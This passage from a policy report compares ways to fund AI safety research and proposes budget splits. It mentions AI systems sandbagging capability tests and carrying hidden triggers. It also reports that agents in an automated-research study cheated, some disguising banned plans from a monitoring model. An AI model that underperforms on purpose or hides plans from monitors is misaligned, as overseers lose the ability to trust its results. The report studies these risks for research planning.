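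Other failures were specific to the host organisation. NIH ran both RADx and RECOVER during the same pandemic, so the agency's general slowness can't explain why only RECOVER drifted for so long. NIH had left RECOVER without anyone who could change the plan. AISI's second round of grants probably depended on staff who left. Superalignment's failure is harder to classify because the structure and the company were both partly to blame. Any team inside a company relies on that company for its budget, but another company might have kept its promise.

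A third group of problems would have affected any funder. Nobody outside OpenAI could plant a trojan in GPT-3, however their work was funded. Prize organisers, FRO founders and the Superalignment team all struggled to say what a solution to alignment would look like. Experienced people are also scarce, both to lead new organisations, as Resolution acknowledges, and to review proposals, as UKRI found in 2020.

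The most damaging failures, at RECOVER and Superalignment, came largely from decisions made by the organisations that hosted them. For a funder, choosing who will run the work may therefore matter more than choosing between a prize and an ARPA-style programme, and may deserve more time.

### Most of the cases are hybrids

DARPA, an ARPA-style agency, designed the AI Cyber Challenge as a prize but had awarded most of the money before the final began. TrojAI paid its teams under contract but ranked them on a public leaderboard. The Alignment Project used expert panels to choose its grants, then added advisers and monthly milestones. The UK AI Security Institute also lists venture capital from private funders among the support on offer. ARIA's cancelled award combined paid preparation, a competition and something close to a focused research organisation.

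This makes it risky to credit results to a single type of funding. If a funder copied the AI Cyber Challenge but paid only the winners, university teams might never enter, and the funder would conclude that prizes don't work when the actual problem was the lack of seed money.

Azoulay and colleagues offer a more useful description, which asks where the ideas come from and who controls the work. The cases fit their scheme roughly like this:

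| | Researchers control the work | Funder shares control |
|---|---|---|
| **Funder sets the problem** | Fast Grants, AI Cyber Challenge, ARC's contest | HACMS, TrojAI, Safeguarded AI, RADx Tech |
| **Researchers propose the problem** | Resolution | Alignment Project, Lean FRO |

Under this classification, the Alignment Project resembles venture capital more than an ordinary research grant, because applicants supplied the ideas and AISI stayed involved. But the classification doesn't account for when funders pay, so it groups Fast Grants with the AI Cyber Challenge. That timing matters to a small laboratory that needs money for salaries in advance.

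Azoulay and colleagues also suspect that the parts of the ARPA model work best together. For example, a manager with the freedom to choose unusual projects may need the power to stop the bad ones. They suggest that agencies borrowing only some of the parts will do worse, but note that researchers hadn't tested this for research programmes. RADx Tech borrowed the close management but let panels choose the projects, and it still did well. That counts against a strong version of the idea, though nobody knows how RADx would have done with one powerful manager.

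### Experiments on money and time

Because the cases differ in many ways, a funder would learn more from grants that differ in only one, but these are hard to find. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, examined 222,041 grants to large American research institutions and found that each extra year usually came with about $500,000 more. Fewer than 1.5% of the grants were both longer than six years and smaller than $1 million. Comparing long grants with short ones therefore mostly means comparing large grants with small ones too.

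Myers and Tham got around this with a survey. They asked American professors to imagine suddenly receiving a grant for any research they liked, and varied its size and length at random. The professors then chose from five ways it might change their work:

- Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on professors without permanent jobs.
- Larger grants encouraged professors to expand existing projects, while smaller ones led more of them to explore something new.
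- Both longer and larger grants made professors less concerned with speed.
- Neither size nor length affected how much they would focus on accuracy.

Changing a grant by a realistic amount, about 15% to 30%, moved the share of professors choosing a strategy by only one or two percentage points. A funder that shortens its grants to make people hurry may therefore gain little. Myers and Tham also think much of the racing in science is for resources, so researchers might put some of the extra haste into winning their next grant.

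In another part of the survey, they estimated how professors weigh a grant's size against its length. They assumed that the value of a grant of *A* dollars lasting *D* years is proportional to *A*<sup>γ</sup> × *D*<sup>1−γ</sup>, and found that γ is about 0.8, so a 1% increase in money is worth about four times as much as a 1% increase in length. Under this formula, a typical professor with a three-year grant of $600,000 would give up about $42,000 to have a fourth year. The average across the survey was about $50,000.

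Professors whose research needed a lot of equipment, or who could easily get other funding, cared more about money. Myers and Tham conclude that the terms of a grant affect who applies more than how the winners behave. On this view, the Howard Hughes investigators may have succeeded because their long, generous grants attracted and kept a certain kind of scientist, which differs from the usual explanation.

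Random assignment lets the survey separate the effects of money and time, which the Hughes comparison can't do. But the professors were predicting their own behaviour, and nobody measured what they later discovered. Most also had other grants to fall back on, unlike an independent safety researcher with one year of funding.

### Who sets the problem, and whether to offer a prize

*Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), by Sabrina Howell and colleagues, comes closer to comparing real funding structures. It examines two kinds of US Air Force competition for small companies. In conventional competitions the Air Force asked for a specific technology, while in open ones companies could suggest anything useful. The researchers compared narrow winners with narrow losers and found that winning an open award led to more venture capital, patents and military contracts, while winning a conventional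 award had no measurable effect on any of them.

This is good evidence about companies near the cut-off, since luck probably decided which side they fell on. It is weaker evidence that openness itself caused the difference, because the open competitions attracted newer companies. Venture capital is also a poor measure of success for a tool whose only customers may be auditors.

Economists have studied prizes mostly through theory and existing contests. Brian Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) compares prizes with research contracts and patents. A prize can attract too many teams, because each one ignores how its entry lowers the others' chances. A contract lets the funder limit the number of teams, but the funder must then judge costs and prospects that researchers usually understand better. ARC's latent-knowledge contest drew many overlapping proposals, which is consistent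 with the problem of too many entrants.

Duplication can be worthwhile. Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani (2011) studied 9,661 software contests and found that adding competitors reduced the effort people made but increased the chance of an exceptional entry, and that the benefit outweighed the loss for the most uncertain problems. A prize also doesn't need to be large. Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas (2012) examined English agricultural prizes from 1839 to 1939 and found that medals mattered more than cash.

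None of these studies compared a prize for one problem with a grant for a similar one. They can help a funder design a prize, but they can't be used to estimate how much sooner a grant would have produced the same result. The nearest practical proposal is from Azoulay and colleagues, who suggest that existing ARPA agencies vary project length, budget size and review frequency. A safety funder could go further by listing 20 problems of similar difficulty and randomly assigning ten to grants and ten to prizes. That would be too few to compare rare breakthroughs, but the funder could learn a good deal about delays, costs and who applied.

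## Which structure suits which kind of safety research

Nobody has assigned similar safety problems to different funding structures at random, so a funder has to reason from the problem itself. Five questions narrow the choice:

1. Can the funder write down the goal? Prizes and focused research organisations (FROs) need a precise goal from the start. Without one, somebody has to use judgement as the work goes along, either the researchers or a programme manager.
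2. Is success cheap to check? If it is, a funder can offer a prize without tying up experts as judges.
3. Are the promising approaches known? If so, the funder can pick a few teams and pay them directly. If not, it is better to let many people try different ideas, through open grants or a prize.
4. Does the work need frontier models or a lot of computing power? Few small teams can pay for these in advance, so a prize would need seed money, and any structure might need an AI company's cooperation.
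5. Is a user waiting? If not, someone has to be responsible for finding one. That is a natural job for a programme manager or an FRO, but not for a researcher with a one-year grant.

The answers below are rough judgements, and individual projects will differ.

| | Clear goal? | Cheap to check? | Known approaches? | Frontier models or much computing? | User waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified software | Yes | Yes, with a proof checker | Yes | Little | Some companies |
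| Tests for dangerous capabilities and hidden behaviour | Partly | Yes, for planted behaviour | Some | Yes | Auditors and developers |
| Interpretability | Rarely | Rarely | Disputed | Usually | Few |
| Alignment theory | Rarely | Proofs are, their relevance isn't | No | Little | No |
| Audit methods | Partly | No, it takes trials at companies | Many, from other industries | Access matters more | Yes, by law |

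### Verified software

An FRO suits verified software best when the field lacks a shared tool, because someone has to maintain the tool after the researchers publish their papers. A funder with a deadline should support an existing organisation, such as the Lean FRO, before starting another. An ARPA-style programme is the next best choice, and is better than an FRO for applying known tools to a particular machine, as HACMS did. DARPA is also trying a less demanding approach in its TRACTOR project, which aims to translate C programs into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors.

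The main argument against an FRO is that building a better tool doesn't create demand for it, as the slow spread of HACMS's methods showed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists public procurement and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet) among the ways to encourage protective technology. A government that refused to buy unverified control software might achieve more than another FRO.

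### Tests for dangerous capabilities and hidden behaviour

Safety tests can check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or look for hidden triggers like TrojAI's. An ARPA-style programme suits these tests best because the models change so quickly. Its manager can add a round for each new kind of model, pay several teams whose methods work better in combination, and keep the test models secret. A prize is a close second because a computer can score the search for a planted trigger.

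Under either structure, teams may learn to find only what the organisers planted. An AI system that developed a harmful behaviour by itself might leave different traces, or it might fail a capability test on purpose. A programme could reduce this problem by paying a separate group to hide behaviour in new ways, without telling the detector teams how.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's internal workings, and the methods they favour change over time. Delaney cites the decline of sparse autoencoders, the method Leo Gao and colleagues used on GPT-4, as a reason for caution about prizes that specify an approach. Peer-reviewed grants are safer because a team can usually switch methods partway through. Prizes are the second choice and suit puzzles with a definite answer, such as finding Jane Street's hidden triggers.

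But open grants could leave the funder with dozens of unrelated findings about models that nobody uses any more. AI companies have better access to the most important models and could do much of this work themselves. The case for outside grants depends partly on whether the companies will publish what they find, including results that make their products look unsafe.

### Alignment theory

Theorists need time more than computing power. Peer-reviewed grants of three to five years would suit them best, with the freedom to change direction that the Howard Hughes biologists had. A dedicated team such as Resolution is the second-best option, and may be better if theorists and experimenters need to work together every day. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that alignment research is held back more by the difficulty of turning vague worries into precise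 questions than by the work of running experiments. He wants funders to invest in people who are good at choosing what to study.

A funder could pay for three years of theory and get nothing usable before the deadline, without knowing whether the work was on track. If the deadline were certain and close, that risk would be a good reason to spend the money elsewhere. But forecasts of the deadline differ by decades, so it is only a reason to limit the theory budget.

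### Audit methods

Auditors have the nearest deadline, but researchers can't develop audit methods alone in a laboratory. They need a company's records, staff and unreleased models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information and covers the company's risks as a whole.
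- **Level 3** takes still less on trust from the company.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

They think levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, and want governments, charities and companies to pay for research and trials. Several of them work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so they might benefit from that spending.

Grants with quick review are the best choice for the first Illinois audits because they could bring together accountants, existing AI testers and a willing company within weeks. An ARPA-style programme is second best, but it would suit levels 3 and 4 better because somebody has to fit the technical, legal and security work together.

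The more serious shortage may be of auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) point out in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law creates no licence or register for auditors. Accounting firms can check a company against written rules but have to add expertise in frontier models. AI testing groups have that expertise, but many have research relationships with the developers, and an auditor can't share a financial interest with the company it audits. The two founded an AI assurance company, so they hope to fill this gap themselves, but they are right that a method is useless without someone qualified and independent to apply it. Some of the grants should therefore pay to train auditors.

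### What automated research changes

Clear goals and easily checked results also help predict whether AI agents can do the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an early experiment at Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the weak-teacher problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the gap between the teacher's score and the student's potential. The agents closed 97% in five days, at a total cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

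In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied the idea to ten alignment failures, such as leaking private information. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method and described it in a short paper.
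2. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
3. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of one gap and 10% of another scored √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, rather than the 0.5 an ordinary average would give. An agent therefore gained little by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

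According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen. Human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours.

This comparison overstates the agents' advantage. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20%, but the agents' method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine the promising ones.

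Even so, an agent cost only about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher's pay for an eight-hour day, though that figure excludes the cost of the chips.

When the search is this cheap, good benchmarks become the scarce resource. Agents that worked on only one benchmark didn't find a method that generalised, so a funder needs several for each problem and a hidden one for the final check. The design stage gets longer and the research stage much shorter. A funder planning a prize for the best score should spend a few thousand pounds on agents first, because they might reach the target in a weekend.

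The funder has to pay for monitoring too. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, but a few agents tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and later ones might.

### Problems without a score

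A high score on small models doesn't guarantee success on large ones. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In the more successful August study, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on an automated behaviour test. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training had closed 72%.

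In both studies the agents had a number to improve. Much of alignment research has no such number, and Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect trouble there. One is that people must judge what an experiment on today's models implies about a far more capable system, and those judgements may be consistently wrong. If developers train agents to satisfy human reviewers, the agents will learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining mistakes will be ones reviewers miss.

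Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if the tests are independent, but one in ten if they share a single blind spot. A reviewer who saw ten clean results and assumed independence would be far too confident. In most sciences a later experiment would expose the error, but an AI company might release the dangerous system first.

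Funders can't yet leave the judging to AI either, since current models do little better than chance at picking the stronger of two safety proposals. Models are better at proving theorems. In March 2026 Africa estimated that automation of well-defined theory might lag behind automation of experimental work by 6 to 12 months. Seven months later OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture. AI may therefore already be able to prove many of the theorems that alignment researchers want, but people still have to decide which theorems would make a real system safer.

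Chen and colleagues also expect harder failures to slow the agents down. Some may appear only when an AI system works for days at a time, so each trial would take days instead of 30 minutes. They worry that alignment will improve more slowly than AI's general abilities, for which feedback is easier to get. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also forecasts that automation will speed up most capabilities research before most safety research.

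### Computing power as funding

Automated research makes computing power more valuable to safety researchers, and some companies now donate it. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged $50 million of computing a year for five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). The beneficiaries include Imperial College London, the Oxford-led laboratory BOLD and the University College London-led project SOFAIR. One year of the donation is worth more than the whole Alignment Project and, at $22 per agent-hour, would keep about 260 agents running all year.

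However, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) notes that the pledge is for computing capacity, not grant payments, and that the cloud companies and terms were still unsettled. Researchers can't use donated chips to pay salaries or the fees for a commercial model such as Claude. Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026) reports that Imperial had not said which projects would benefit a week after the announcement. Given OpenAI's vague promise to its Superalignment team, researchers would be wise to ask for amounts and dates in writing.

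Smaller grants can also be useful. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. It suggests projects such as testing whether a safety feature survives when somebody retrains an open model. With the credits, a small team could do that without owning any chips.

A funder that buys computing power should release it in stages. It could start with a small amount and add more only if results on hidden tests keep improving as spending rises. If the results stop improving, the money can go to people or better benchmarks instead.

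### Dividing £100 million

Suppose a funder has £100 million on 1 December 2026 and two deadlines. The Illinois audit duty begins in 13 months, on 1 January 2028, and the funder assumes that a much more capable generation of AI systems will arrive in 36 months, on 1 December 2029.

The table shows time to use, in months. The figures are assumptions based loosely on the earlier cases. Selection for the open call takes seven months, as it did in the Alignment Project, and the ARPA-style programme has an 18-month first phase, as HACMS did.

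| | Design | Selection | Start-up | Research | Adoption | Total | In use by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for a better score | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 12 | December 2027 |
| Quick grants to adapt existing tools | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 13 | January 2028 |
| Short contest scored by computer | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 16 | April 2028 |
| Open call with peer review | 2 | 7 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 28 | April 2029 |
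| Large prize with seed money | 6 | 2 | 1 | 18 | 6 | 33 | September 2029 |
| ARPA-style programme, first phase | 6 | 5 | 1 | 18 | 6 | 36 | December 2029 |
| New FRO | 2 | 10 | 6 | 24 | 6 | 48 | December 2030 |

Only automated search and quick grants can produce results before the audit duty begins, and the grants would finish just in time. A short contest would finish three months late, but its results could still help with audits later in 2028.

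Every structure except a new FRO can meet the December 2029 deadline. The ARPA-style programme would only just make it, and if its manager spent 18 months on design, as can happen at ARPA-E, it would be a year late. The funder could save some time by starting with TrojAI's published models and testing software. It could also put auditors on the programme from the beginning, so that adoption overlaps with research.

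Here is a reasonable way to divide the money, with a second version for a funder who expects the new generation after only 18 months:

| | New systems after 36 months | New systems after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Quick grants for audit methods and existing tools | £20m | £35m |
| ARPA-style programme on tests for dangerous capabilities and hidden behaviour | £30m | £0 |
| Peer-reviewed grants for interpretability and theory | £20m | £10m |
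| Short contests | £5m | £10m |
| Computing power, benchmarks and automated research | £15m | £30m |
| Reserve | £10m | £15m |

In the 36-month version, half of the quick-grant money would pay for trial audits and training. The rest would maintain tools such as Lean and improve existing safety tests. The ARPA-style programme would get the largest share because people are waiting to use its tests and somebody has to keep them up to date as models change. The peer-reviewed grants would support about 44 projects at the Alignment Project's average of £450,000. The reserve would let the funder respond to problems that nobody has noticed yet, without cancelling other work.

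An 18-month deadline would fall on 1 June 2028, when the ARPA-style teams would be only six months into their research. The funder should therefore split that programme's £30 million equally between quick grants and automated research. It should still hire a programme manager, who could run the quick grants and stop the ones that weren't working. Half of the money for peer-reviewed grants would move to contests and the reserve. The other £10 million would stay in peer-reviewed grants, whose projects would finish too late for June 2028 but would be valuable if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

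A funder who can't decide between the forecasts could begin with the 36-month version and review it in June 2027. By then the ARPA-style programme would have finished its design stage and spent little beyond salaries, so nearly all of its £30 million would still be available. There would be just enough time before June 2028 for another 12-month automated search, or for more quick grants, which would take 11 months because the funder could reuse the first call. A review in December 2027 would be too late to start either the search or the grants, and the funder would already have signed contracts with the ARPA-style teams.
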